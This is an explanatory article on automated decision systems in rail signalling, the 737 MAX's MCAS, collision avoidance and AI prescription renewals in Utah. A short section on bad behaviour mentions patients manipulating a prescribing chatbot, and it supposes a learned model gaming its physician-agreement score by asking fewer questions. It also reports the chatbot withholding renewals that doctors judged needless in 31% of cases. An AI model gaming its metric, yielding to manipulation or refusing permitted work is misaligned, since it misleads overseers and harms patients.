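# Automated decisions in rail, aviation and prescribing, and how they can go wrong

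## Machines that decide, and what makes a decision high-stakes

Railways, airlines and health services leave some safety decisions to software. On a railway, software sets how fast and how far a train may run. In an aircraft, it moves the control surfaces, the parts of the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. In medicine, it warns prescribers about dangerous drug combinations, proposes treatments and, in one American state since early 2026, takes part in renewing prescriptions. Most of this software follows rules that engineers or clinicians wrote, but a smaller and newer part learned its behaviour from data.

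On the Washington Metrorail, trackside equipment sends each train a speed command that depends on whether other trains occupy the track ahead. The control centre does not receive these commands and cannot change them, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) can push the nose down while the pilot is flying by hand. It does this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. AVweb's *Review Panel* explains that Boeing added MCAS to reproduce the control forces that pilots knew from earlier 737s.

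In Utah, a patient whose blood-pressure tablets are running out can answer questions online. A program from the company Doctronic then recommends another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, or passes the case to a doctor. The pilot began with 192 drugs for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

All three are automated decision systems, which are software that turns information about a situation into a recommendation or an action without a person working out each case. "Decide" here means only that, so a speed command counts as a decision even though the equipment that issues it has no concept of a train.

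### How much power the output has

Authority is how far a system's output takes effect by itself. It comes in three grades.

- Advice changes nothing until a person acts on it. Doctronic's program has worked at this grade so far. A physician must approve each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) still described that arrangement in October 2026.
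- A default takes effect unless a person changes it. Metrorail's automatic train operation accelerates the train, holds its speed and stops it at the platform, but the operator in the cab can switch to manual.
- An action takes effect at once, and a person can at most counter it afterwards. MCAS moves the stabilizer without asking anybody.

The same program can move from one grade to the next with no change to its code. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out a plan for Doctronic that works this way. At first, the program gives advice, and a physician must approve every renewal before it goes out. Next, its decision becomes the default, and a physician reviews each renewal soon after it has gone out. Finally, a physician reviews only a random sample, which brings the program very close to action.

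The letter was a reply to 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, who had asked Utah to suspend the scheme because they worried it would come to authorize refills without enough clinical oversight. The department refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a fair answer about the first phase, but it doesn't settle much about the later ones.

The grades overlap. A default that nobody has time to change is, in practice, an action. An airborne collision-avoidance system can issue a resolution advisory, which tells pilots to climb or descend. This is formally advice, but crews train to follow it within seconds.

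A machine's authority can also be limited. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), says that after Boeing's redesign, MCAS stops moving the stabilizer at a point that leaves the pilots enough control over the aircraft's pitch. Authority also lasts only while the equipment is engaged. Washington's rail safety commission, WMSC (2026), recorded that in March 2025 a Metrorail operator switched from automatic to manual without permission and moved a train with no speed commands.

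### Written rules and learned behaviour

In a rule-based system, people wrote out the decision logic. Metrorail's automatic operation has a rule for running speed that fits on one line:

running speed = the lowest of (permitted speed, schedule speed, station-stop speed)

The permitted speed comes from the collision protection, the schedule speed from the software that keeps trains on time, and the station-stop speed from the braking curve into the next platform. Anyone can read this rule and see that the timetable can never make a train exceed the safe limit, provided the permitted speed is correct.

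In a learned model the logic comes from data or from trial and error. For example, developers collect photographs of skin with a dermatologist's score for each, and a fitting procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs are close to the scores. Nobody writes the resulting rule down, and usually nobody could. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health, another company in Utah's programme, that rates acne from five photographs of the face and picks a medicine from a short list. Software that grades skin from pictures is almost always learned, because no one knows how to write explicit rules for judging skin from pixels. Doctronic's program is very probably learned too, because AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) calls it an AI chatbot, and present-day chatbots run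 on language models, which developers fit to enormous quantities of text.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and a training procedure adjusts it towards those that score more reward. The system gets only a score, with no correct answers to copy, so its behaviour depends heavily on what the designers chose to score. They normally run the trial and error in a simulator, because errors on a real railway could be dangerous. The language models behind chatbots are usually also trained partly by reinforcement learning, with reward for the answers that human raters prefer.

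Most systems with direct authority in rail and aviation are rule-based, partly because some are old and partly because engineers and regulators want to trace each output back to a written requirement. Metrorail's control system, for example, dates from the early 1970s. When the FAA wanted MCAS to give a single nose-down command per event, Boeing could write that into the control laws, and the FAA could test for it. Readable rules can still be hard to review. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the aircraft.

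Automated systems often combine learned and rule-based parts. Utah's scheme sets written limits on its prescribing programs. For example, Legion Health's program for psychiatric refills must hand the patient to a clinician on any sign of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. This handover is called escalation.

| Field | Function | What is decided | Authority | Rule-based or learned |
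|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Train protection (Metrorail) | The highest speed a train may run at this moment | Action | Rule-based |
| Rail | Schedule adjustment (Metrorail) | A new running speed and acceleration for a train off its timetable | Action, below the protection limit | Rule-based |
| Rail | Automatic train operation (Metrorail) | When to accelerate, brake and stop at a platform | Default | Rule-based |
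| Aviation | MCAS (737 MAX) | Nose-down movement of the stabilizer | Action, up to a limit | Rule-based |
| Aviation | Sensor disagreement message (737 MAX) | Whether to warn the crew that two sensors differ | Advice | Rule-based |
| Aviation | Collision avoidance | Whether to tell the crew to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed | Advice that crews are expected to follow | Rule-based |
| Prescribing | Drug-interaction alert | Whether to warn a prescriber about a combination | Advice | Mostly rule-based |
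| Prescribing | Doctronic renewals (Utah) | Whether to renew an existing prescription | Advice in October 2026; default and sampled action planned | Learned, inside written limits |
| Prescribing | Nolla acne treatment (Utah) | Which of eight topical medicines to prescribe | Advice for the first 100 patients, then default, then sampled action | Learned, inside written limits |

Learned models are typically vulnerable to distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and those it handles in use. A model trained mostly on evenly lit faces may score a badly lit one wrongly with no sign of a problem. Written rules are also vulnerable when they rest on an assumption that stops being true, but a reader can at least find that assumption in the rule.

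Under Doctronic's original agreement, the program could become eligible for its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. The revised terms, described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, require 250 for each group of medicines. This is an improvement because 250 renewals made up largely of blood-pressure tablets would have provided little evidence about antidepressants. Even under the new rule, patients in the second phase may differ from the early volunteers in age, health or candour.

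### What makes a decision high-stakes

Four properties make a decision high-stakes: an error can do severe harm, there is little chance to undo the harm, there is little time to intervene, and the people harmed did not choose the risk. Few decisions have all four in full, so how high the stakes are is a matter of degree.

Severity depends on how many people could be hurt as well as how badly. A full Metrorail car holds 175 people and a typical train has six cars, so a single speed command can affect about a thousand passengers.

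The worse the harm from a wrong answer, and the harder it is to undo, the less willing Utah's policy office is to try an automated system. Decisions of the same kind can carry very different risks. Renewing flecainide, a heart-rhythm medicine that can itself set off dangerous rhythms, takes the same few clicks as renewing a tablet for mild hypertension, but a mistake could do far more harm. Utah has taken flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate, off Doctronic's list since the pilot began.

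The fields differ most in how much time people have to intervene. A pharmacist may have hours or days to query a doubtful prescription, whereas a pilot may have seconds to act. The FAA required the 737 MAX to be designed so that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight does not depend on how promptly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This implies that a pilot's ability to intervene is not a safeguard if the pilot has to act fast.

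The last property is unchosen risk. An airline passenger has no say in the aircraft's control laws or equipment. On the 737 MAX, the message that warns of disagreeing sensors originally worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator, and hardly any passenger could have known whether their aircraft had one. Boeing has since made the message standard. A patient who signs up for online prescription renewal has chosen more of the risk, but probably has no way to judge the software.

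An automated system's authority is separate from the stakes of its decisions, as acne treatment shows. Nolla's app may start a patient on a new medicine, which Doctronic's may not do, and the required physician checks later drop to a minimum of 10% of prescriptions a month, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports. That gives the app a lot of authority, but the usual side effects are only redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, also argues that the stakes are low. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument seems right as far as it goes, since pharmacies sell some of these drugs over the counter. High authority is worrying when the stakes are also high, and today most systems that combine the two are rule-based.

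### Failing safely

A fail-safe system is designed so that a detected fault leads to a safe condition. For example, the *Railroad Accident Brief* on a Metrorail train describes a malfunctioning track circuit that produced a command of 0 mph, so every train had to stop there and get permission by radio to continue, which delayed passengers.

This works on a railway because a speed command that is too low makes a train late, while one that is too high can kill people. It works only for faults that the equipment detects.

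An aircraft in flight cannot be made safe by stopping it. The nearest equivalent is an automated function that switches off and leaves the pilots with an aircraft they can fly. Boeing's redesign, for example, includes a monitor that shuts down erroneous stabilizer commands.

In prescribing, it isn't obvious whether approving or refusing is safer, because refusing a renewal can leave a patient with high blood pressure without tablets. When Doctronic's program held a renewal back, the reviewing doctors thought it too cautious in 31% of cases, according to figures in Origo. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample is small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the percentage is rough. Still, it suggests that unnecessary refusals are a real problem, and that a program built to refuse every uncertain case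 would not be fail-safe in the railway's sense.

### What counts as bad behaviour

For safety purposes, bad behaviour is any output or missing output that exposes people to a risk the system's users and regulators did not accept. A narrower definition, such as "malfunction", would leave out cases in which every component worked. The broad definition covers at least five kinds of bad behaviour.

- A fault: a sensor, a circuit or a piece of code does not do what its designers intended.
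- Correct execution of a wrong specification. The original MCAS software moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount with each command, wherever the stabilizer already stood. The software did what its control law required, and the FAA had Boeing change the law.
- Manipulation by outsiders. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) mentions the concern that patients with an addiction could talk the program into supplying them. Outside testers did find potential weaknesses under hostile use, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, though the office judged that the scheme's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely.
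- Hidden interests of the maker. A company that earned money on each renewal would have a motive to tune its program against escalation. Utah says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, which is at least a sign that the regulator takes the motive seriously.
- A learned system pursuing something other than its designers meant. Nolla's app must agree with its reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases before it moves to lighter supervision. If developers trained a model directly on such a figure, it might raise its score by asking questions that turn up less to disagree about. This is a hypothetical case, and nothing suggests that Nolla or Doctronic has built anything of the kind.

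Only the maker's hidden interests and the learned system's unintended objective involve anything like a purpose that conflicts with the user's. A broken track circuit has no purpose, and neither did the fixed step in the MCAS control law. A patient who fools a prescribing program by lying has a purpose, but it is the patient's, not the program's.

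## What automated systems decide on the railway

A train at main-line speed needs more than a kilometre to stop, and its driver often can't see that far. Railways therefore use equipment beside the track and on board to work out how far the line is clear, and to brake a train that goes too fast or too far. This equipment is almost entirely rule-based. Railways have introduced learned models for tasks less directly tied to braking, mainly to suggest which train should go first and, in trials, to spot obstacles.

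### From the rails to the brakes

When a regional train approaches a junction at 160 km/h, the signalling must detect whether the track ahead is empty before the train may enter. The classic device for this is the track circuit. Engineers divide the line into sections and feed a small current into the rails at one end of each section. At the other end, the current holds a relay (an electrically operated switch) closed. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current from the relay. The relay then opens, and the signalling treats the section as occupied.

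The circuit is fail-safe because current flows when the track is empty. A broken rail, a cut cable or a dead power supply interrupts the current just as a train does, so the track shows as occupied and trains stop short of it. If a train's arrival switched the current on instead, a cut cable would look like empty track. The dangerous faults are those that keep the relay closed while a train is on the track, such as rust that insulates the wheels from the rails, or a stray signal like the one that led to the 2009 Fort Totten collision in Washington.

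Next comes the interlocking, which controls the signals and the points, the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another. A signaller, or a computer, requests a route through the junction. The interlocking grants it only if

every section of the route is clear, AND all its points are locked in the right position, AND no conflicting route is set.

This logic is older than computers. Until the end of 2025, signallers at Mühldorf am Inn in Bavaria worked levers and cranks in an installation dating from 1899, according to Bloomberg's *Century-Old Signals Hold Back Advance of AI Trains in Germany*, and nearly a fifth of the German state railway's interlockings are still mechanical.

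Once the route is locked, the train can receive a movement authority, which permits it to run to a stated point and sets the speed limits on the way. On older lines the driver reads it from signals beside the track. The European Train Control System (ETCS) shows it on a screen in the cab. In ETCS Level 2, a computer at the control centre sends it by radio. Germany had ETCS on only 683 of its more than 33,000 kilometres of line at the end of 2025.

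Finally, a computer on the train checks that the driver can still stop before the authority runs out. The distance it needs is

d = v × t + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold and a the deceleration. With a delay of 5 seconds and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², which are plausible round figures for a passenger train, our train at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) needs about 222 + 1,411 = 1,633 metres. At 80 km/h it would need about 460 metres, because the second term grows with the square of the speed. On slippery rails, where the brakes might manage only 0.5 m/s², the distance from 160 km/h rises to about 2,200 metres.

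The on-board computer solves the equation for speed. If the authority ends in 1,000 metres, the highest speed from which this train can still stop in time is about 123 km/h. If the driver goes faster, the computer gives a warning, and if the driver does not slow down, it cuts the power and applies the brakes. Real systems also allow for gradients and for errors in the train's estimate of its position.

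The computer can control the train directly, but only to slow it down. Stopping is usually safe because a stationary train can't run into anything, and the same track circuits keep other trains away from it. Exceptions, such as stopping in a tunnel full of smoke, come up again in the argument about running trains without staff.

### How reliable the protection has to be

European railway standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. Level 4 is the usual target for interlockings and train protection. At this level, a function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours of operation, or about 11,400 years.

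Testing alone cannot establish that a system meets level 4. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous failures is below one in 100 million hours, a manufacturer would need about 300 million hours without one, which would take a thousand installations 34 years. The case for level 4 therefore rests mostly on the design. Engineers write down the requirements and trace the code back to them. They run two or three computers in parallel and accept an output only when enough of them produce it. An independent assessor then reviews the documentation.

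This kind of argument is hard to make for a learned model. An assessor can't trace the model's millions of fitted numbers to written requirements, and two copies of the same model will make the same mistake. Testing still provides evidence, but only about cases like those tested, and it would never total 300 million hours.

Railways keep machine-learning components outside the layer that prevents collisions. A learned planner may request a route, and the interlocking checks the request as it would a signaller's. As long as the interlocking works, a bad plan delays trains or jams a station, but it doesn't put two trains on the same piece of track. Equipment certified to Level 4 still depends on the data that reaches it, as the loss of temporary speed limits on the Cambrian line in Wales showed in 2017.

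### From a supervised driver to an empty cab

The rail industry uses grades of automation (GoA) to describe how much of the driving a machine does. In grade 0, which is below the four in the table, a driver runs the train on sight, as on a tram.

| Grade | Who does what | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 1 | A driver drives, and equipment brakes the train if it exceeds its authority | Most main lines with train protection |
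| GoA 2 | Software accelerates and stops the train, while a driver watches the track and can take over | Washington Metrorail, several London Underground lines |
| GoA 3 | Software drives, and an attendant elsewhere on the train handles doors and emergencies | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| GoA 4 | The train needs no staff aboard | Vancouver, Montreal, Honolulu, Nuremberg, several Paris metro lines |

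None of these grades requires machine learning. Vancouver has run driverless trains on written rules since the mid-1980s. Faster trains don't necessarily have a higher grade. According to Boursorama, trains on a Chinese line have run automatically at 350 km/h since 2019. A driver stays in the cab, so the line is GoA 2.

The higher grades differ mainly in who deals with unexpected events, such as a person on the track or a fire in a carriage. At GoA 4, the operator has to prevent these events through the design of the railway, detect them with sensors, or handle them from a control room.

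### Washington and Los Angeles

Metrorail's trains could drive themselves from the start, but WMATA, which runs the system, turned the function off after the 2009 collision. WMATA restored it on the Red Line on 15 December 2024, with a train operator always in the cab, as described in Mass Transit's *WMATA to begin first phase of automatic train operation on Red Line*. By then it had replaced older track circuits and added software that alerts controllers to possible faults in train detection.

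The return did not go smoothly. By the start of April 2025, the Red Line had recorded about 220 station overruns, in which a train stops beyond its proper place at the platform. Lukert (2025) reported in *Even more automation could be coming to Metro* that the whole system had 144 in all of 2023. Scaled to a year, the Red Line's count is roughly five times that total for all six lines. Washington's rail safety commission advised WMATA to postpone further automation.

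An overrun is a failure of the software that stops trains at platforms. The figures show that a function which had worked decades earlier could return with a defect that passengers noticed. The separate collision protection was still in place, so the overruns are not evidence that trains nearly collided.

WMATA extended automatic operation to the Green and Yellow lines in spring 2025. Bonk (2025) reported in *Metro takes next steps toward full automation of rail system* that operators would still drive by hand in bad weather, around track work and at some other times, partly to keep their skills sharp. The remaining lines followed later that year.

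In April 2026 WMATA's board backed a $913 million plan to prepare the Red Line for full automation. The money would pay for platform-edge doors at all 27 stations and newer signalling that lets trains run closer together. Streetsblog USA's *The Simple Design Change That Could Open the Doors to Automated Rail* (2026) explains that the doors keep people and rubbish off the track, which gives the software a more controlled environment.

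Trains could run with no one in the cab by 2032, according to FOX 5 DC's *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains*, or as early as 2033, according to KSL's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*. Both dates depend on federal money and on the new level of automation passing safety certification.

Los Angeles's transport agency wants to build a fully automated subway under the Santa Monica Mountains rather than convert an old line. The subway would have platform doors and shorter, more frequent trains than the agency's existing lines. The project is still in environmental review.

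The main argument for driverless trains is that they can run more often. Without a driver to pay, an extra train costs little to run, so an operator can afford one every few minutes all day. In Streetsblog New York City's *Automatic For The People?* (2026), Blair Lorenzo of the Effective Transit Alliance, a New York advocacy group, makes this argument for a planned line between Brooklyn and Queens. Supporters also expect fewer human errors. Vance Tsuda, who directs Honolulu's driverless Skyline, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by KSL, that a person is far more likely than a machine to miss an open door and clear a train to leave.

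Unions make two objections to driverless trains. A spokesman for the Washington union says in *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line* (Ryan, 2026) that Metro has about $15 billion of outstanding repairs and should do those first. This objection has some merit, because the National Transportation Safety Board traced the 2009 collision to a maintenance problem, and driverless trains would depend on signalling at least as much as today's trains do. John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, also points out that passengers on an unstaffed train would have to evacuate themselves next to a live rail, a risk that platform doors don't address. WMATA's chief executive, Randy Clarke, answers that staff will still respond to emergencies. Under the current plan an attendant might also remain on board, which would resolve much of this second objection.

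The safety record is encouraging, but there is less evidence than either side suggests. Tsuda says that Honolulu has had no crash or injury associated with automation. But the line opened only three years ago, and zero events in three years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to one a year. Driverless lines elsewhere have had accidents. In Yokohama in 2019, an unattended train set off backwards from a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an automatic train collided with one that a staff member was driving manually, injuring more than 200 people.

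Decades of ordinary service in Vancouver and Paris are probably better evidence about the safety of driverless trains than any of these cases. But accident rates on driverless and driver-operated lines would be hard to compare, because driverless lines tend to be newer and many have platform doors, which prevent falls with or without a driver.

### Which train waits

The interlocking stops two trains from entering a junction together, but it doesn't determine which should go first. That decision is called dispatching. Suppose a slow regional train is on time, an express is three minutes late, and both need the same track. If the regional train goes first, the express gets stuck behind it and loses another six minutes. If the express goes first, the regional train waits four minutes, so this order adds less total delay. The better choice could change if passengers on the regional train have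 a connection to catch, or if the waiting train blocks a platform that a third train needs.

Ten trains can pass through one junction in about 3.6 million different orders, and each order affects the next junction. Thousands of dispatchers and signallers manage Germany's roughly 40,000 daily train runs, relying mostly on experience.

Deutsche Bahn (DB), the German state railway, has been trying reinforcement learning on this problem. In *Intelligent Railway Capacity and Traffic Management Using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Roets and colleagues describe a system in which each simulated train has its own decision-making agent, and all the agents share one neural network.

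- Each agent receives a branching map of the track ahead of its train, with the state of the points and the positions of nearby trains, plus a summary of trains further away.
- It sets the train's speed, from a fixed list, and the direction of the next points.
- It scores one point for every scheduled stop its train reaches and one for the final destination. A discount makes later points worth less. If the discount factor were 0.99 per 20-second step, for example, a stop reached ten minutes later would score 0.74.

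The score leaves out the timetable, connections and the number of passengers aboard. That is acceptable in a prototype, but in service a badly chosen score would lead to poor priorities.

The researchers trained the system for 13 million steps, or about eight years of simulated traffic. They then tested it on a simulation of the network around Magdeburg, with 29 stations and between 17 and 41 trains. It completed 94% of train runs, both in normal conditions and when they blocked a busy central track. About one run in seventeen did not reach all its stops. A greedy rule that sends every train at full speed along a randomly chosen route completed 14% to 16%, but this is a very weak baseline because the rule does not coordinate trains.

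An earlier DB study compared a learned model with conventional optimisation, in which a solver searches systematically for the schedule with the least delay. *Building the Traffic Management of the Future with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary from Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the rail digitisation programme that ran the work, reports that the learned model clearly beat the solver in six of seven disruption scenarios when it had trained on the same scenario it then had to solve, so it could more or less memorise the answer. A model facing unfamiliar scenarios beat the solver in only two of the seven. In one scenario with 25 trains, that model left an average delay of 1,037 seconds per train, compared with 109 for the solver.

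The learned model's main advantage was speed. It produced a plan in 10 to 20 seconds, whereas the solver took its full hour when there were 35 trains, which is too long for a dispatcher to wait, even for a perfect plan.

Work outside DB gives a similar picture. Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, some of them from the Swiss Federal Railways, note in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) that reinforcement learning often does worse than conventional methods and scales badly in dense networks. Their own design uses one learned policy to decide when a train departs and another to steer it. In a simplified grid world with 80 trains, it got about half of them to their destinations, which was better than the alternatives they tried, including a conventional planner. No more than 5% of trains ended up in a deadlock, where trains block each other permanently. However, the test ran every train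 at the same speed, which put the alternatives at a disadvantage because they were built for mixed speeds.

### What dispatchers use now

None of these learned planners controls real trains. DB plans the first operational use of its system in Stuttgart from 2029, at GoA 2, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System*.

The pilot that is furthest along uses conventional optimisation. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, describe a program that takes a snapshot of traffic in one area and searches for the plan with the least total delay at passenger stops, allowing for train priorities. The solver has 60 seconds, and the program passes on a plan only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible one. To avoid an hour-long calculation, the program covers a small area and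 usually plans only about 20 minutes ahead. A learned model suggests likely speed profiles as a starting point, but the solver can discard them.

DB made this choice more for fairness than for safety. DB InfraGO, the part of the group that runs the tracks, must not discriminate between competing train companies. If a rival's train has to wait, its operator may want to know why, and a neural network's decisions are hard to explain.

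DB first piloted the program in Berlin in 2020, and by 2025 it was running in six areas with 500 to 2,200 train runs a day. It only makes suggestions. A dispatcher reads each one in a separate window and, if it looks sensible, phones the signaller who has to carry it out. Dispatchers under pressure sometimes don't pass suggestions on because the phone call takes too long. DB wants to replace the call with buttons that let the dispatcher and then the signaller accept or reject each suggestion. Slides by Richta (2025) show suggestions going straight to the signaller in areas that no dispatcher is monitoring. That would remove one of the two people who now check them, with no change to the optimiser.

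The learned dispatching tool closest to daily use is probably on suburban railways. Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB* describes software that recommends measures to staff during disruptions on the S-Bahn networks of Stuttgart, Rhine-Main and Munich. Zieger and Richta mention that DB's regional train company has been testing reinforcement learning on simulated traffic, probably as part of the same effort. Pitane Blue (2023) reports DB's estimate that the software avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in a year. That is about 160 minutes a day across three large networks, so the benefit seems real but modest if the estimate is right.

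### Seeing what is on the track

Track circuits detect trains, but neither they nor the interlocking detects a fallen tree, a cow or a person. On most railways, the only protection against these obstacles is the driver keeping watch.

Operators of sealed metros keep obstacles out with tunnels, viaducts, fences and platform doors. Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that favours transit automation, argues in the same Associated Press story that trains on fixed rails should be much easier to automate than road vehicles, which meet all kinds of obstacles. However, KSL's *Utah won't pursue autonomous transit, UTA says. Here's the plan instead* reports that Utah's transit agency has no plans for driverless trains because its lines are neither elevated nor underground. Some open lines do run without drivers, such as the mining company Rio Tinto's ore railway in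 Western Australia, but that railway crosses very empty country.

DB showed a different approach at the InnoTrans trade fair in Berlin in September 2026. Its Automated Train uses laser scanners, ultrasonic sensors and infrared cameras to look for hazards, and it can brake by itself. It can travel from a depot to a station without a driver, at up to 40 km/h. Software that recognises objects in camera images, like software that grades skin, is almost always built by machine learning.

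The speed limit strongly affects whether a train can detect a person in time to stop. With the braking figures used earlier, a train at 40 km/h stops in about 144 metres, which is within the range of good sensors. At 160 km/h, the detector would have to recognise a person more than 1.6 kilometres away, perhaps in fog or round a bend.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a detector checks ten images a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in one image in a million. It would cause a needless emergency stop about every 28 hours of running. If Germany's 40,000 daily train runs lasted an hour each, there would be about 1,400 such stops a day. Hard braking can injure standing passengers, so stopping this often would itself be a safety risk. Engineers could make the detector less sensitive, but then it would miss more real obstacles.

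Obstacle detection is therefore where learned components are hardest to keep out of safety-critical decisions. The interlocking still protects trains if a learned dispatcher makes a mistake, but there is no such backup if a learned detector misses a person on an open line and the train has no driver. The 40 km/h limit, a written rule, partly compensates for this by reducing both the distance the detector has to cover and the force of a collision.

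The standard a detector would have to meet for faster running depends on what it replaces. No learned detector is likely to meet level 4 on an open line. Drivers don't meet it either, since a driver at 160 km/h usually can't stop for something that comes into view 500 metres ahead. It seems more reasonable to require the detector to do at least as well as an attentive driver in all the weather that drivers work in. That standard is much lower, but somebody would first have to measure how often drivers miss things.

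## What automated systems decide in aviation

Flight-control computers limit what a pilot can make the aircraft do, collision-avoidance equipment gives crews instructions for avoiding other aircraft, and ground systems process the flight plans that air traffic controllers work from. Nearly all the systems in service follow logic written by people. Learned models are still prototypes, although researchers have been checking one of them for almost a decade.

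### The pilot's input as a request

In older airliners, cables and hydraulics connect the pilot's control column to the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the Airbus A320, the stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which work out how far to move each surface. Pulling back on the stick in cruise sets a target load factor, which is lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, and the computers move the tail surfaces until the aircraft reaches it.

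Envelope protection limits these requests. With the flaps retracted and everything working, an A320's computers keep the load factor between −1 and 2.5, the bank angle below 67 degrees, and the nose between 30 degrees up and 15 degrees down. They also limit the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because above a critical angle the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

The bank limit follows from the load limit. In a level turn,

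load factor = 1 / cos(bank angle)

which gives 2 at 60 degrees and about 2.5 at 67 degrees. In a steeper turn the aircraft would have to exceed its load limit or lose height.

These rules act directly on the aircraft, and on an Airbus the pilot can't override them by pulling harder. On a Boeing 777 the pilot can, because the controls only become harder to move as the aircraft approaches its limits. The Airbus design lets a pilot demand maximum performance in an emergency without having to judge where the stall begins, while the Boeing design lets the pilot exceed the limits in an emergency that the designers didn't foresee.

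The 2009 ditching of an A320 in the Hudson River shows both a benefit and a drawback of letting software limit a pilot's commands. The software let the captain hold the stick fully back without risking a stall, but investigators found that it also damped his nose-up commands in the last seconds, when a slightly higher nose might have softened the impact.

Protection also depends on sensors and computers that can fail. When an A320's computers reject too many inputs, they drop some of the limits and fly by simpler rules, so pilots can lose protection when their instruments are least reliable. Airbus recalled thousands of A320-family aircraft in late 2025 because data in one type of flight-control computer could become corrupted. Other written rules define when an aircraft counts as having landed, and one of them delayed an A320's braking at Warsaw in 1993. Boeing added MCAS, a narrower function,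 to the 737 MAX, which has largely conventional controls.

### How two aircraft agree on who climbs

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes collision avoidance as the last of three layers. The first is airspace design, which, for example, gives eastbound and westbound traffic different altitudes. The second is air traffic controllers, who keep aircraft apart. Collision-avoidance equipment matters mostly in the final minute before a potential collision, if both other layers have failed.

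The equipment that regulators require on larger passenger aircraft is TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and it works out the distance from the time each reply takes. It then applies written rules:

1. Extend both flight paths in straight lines. If the time to the closest approach and the distance at that point are both small enough, an advisory is necessary.
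2. Calculate a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. Choose the direction that gives more vertical separation.
3. Compare the advisories in that direction, and issue the mildest one that gives enough separation.

In an example from the survey, TCAS has chosen "down" as the direction and needs 400 feet of separation. Limiting the climb or levelling off would not achieve this, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS issues that advisory rather than the stronger one of 2,500 feet per minute. Advisories typically come 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

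If both aircraft have TCAS, they must not both climb. The unit on the aircraft with the lower transponder address selects its advisory first and sends the other a message, either "do not climb" or "do not descend". The second unit must then select a compatible advisory. If both units select conflicting advisories at the same moment, the one on the aircraft with the higher address reverses its advisory. This coordination depends on crews following the advisories, but over Überlingen in 2002, one crew followed a controller's conflicting instruction instead.

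TCAS shows that written rules can be hard to manage together even when each one is readable on its own. It uses many if-then rules to handle sensor errors, slow pilot responses and several aircraft at once. Engineers find it difficult to predict how a small change to one rule might affect the collision risk or the number of alerts, so even minor updates need extensive analysis.

### From written rules to a computed table

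Its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), replaces most of these rules with a table of numbers. The table lists the expected penalty for each possible advisory in each situation, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest penalty.

The version for airliners describes a situation with five variables:

- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft
- the aircraft's own vertical speed
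- the other aircraft's vertical speed
- the time until they are no longer separated horizontally
- the previous advisory.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 possible advisories, plus "clear of conflict", which means no action is needed. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also has turn advisories. It bases these on seven variables: distance, the direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory.

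The designers assign a large penalty to a near collision, which researchers usually define as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They assign a small penalty to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, because needless alerts distract crews and lead them to distrust the equipment.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how dynamic programming then fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of potential collision. At time zero, a situation has a high penalty if the aircraft are in the same place and no penalty otherwise. For a situation one step earlier, a model of how aircraft and pilots behave gives the probability of each situation that could follow. The total penalty for an advisory is its own small penalty plus the average of the penalties that follow, weighted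 by those probabilities. The lowest total becomes the penalty for the earlier situation, and the calculation moves back another step. An early version covered as many as 10 million situations and took about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

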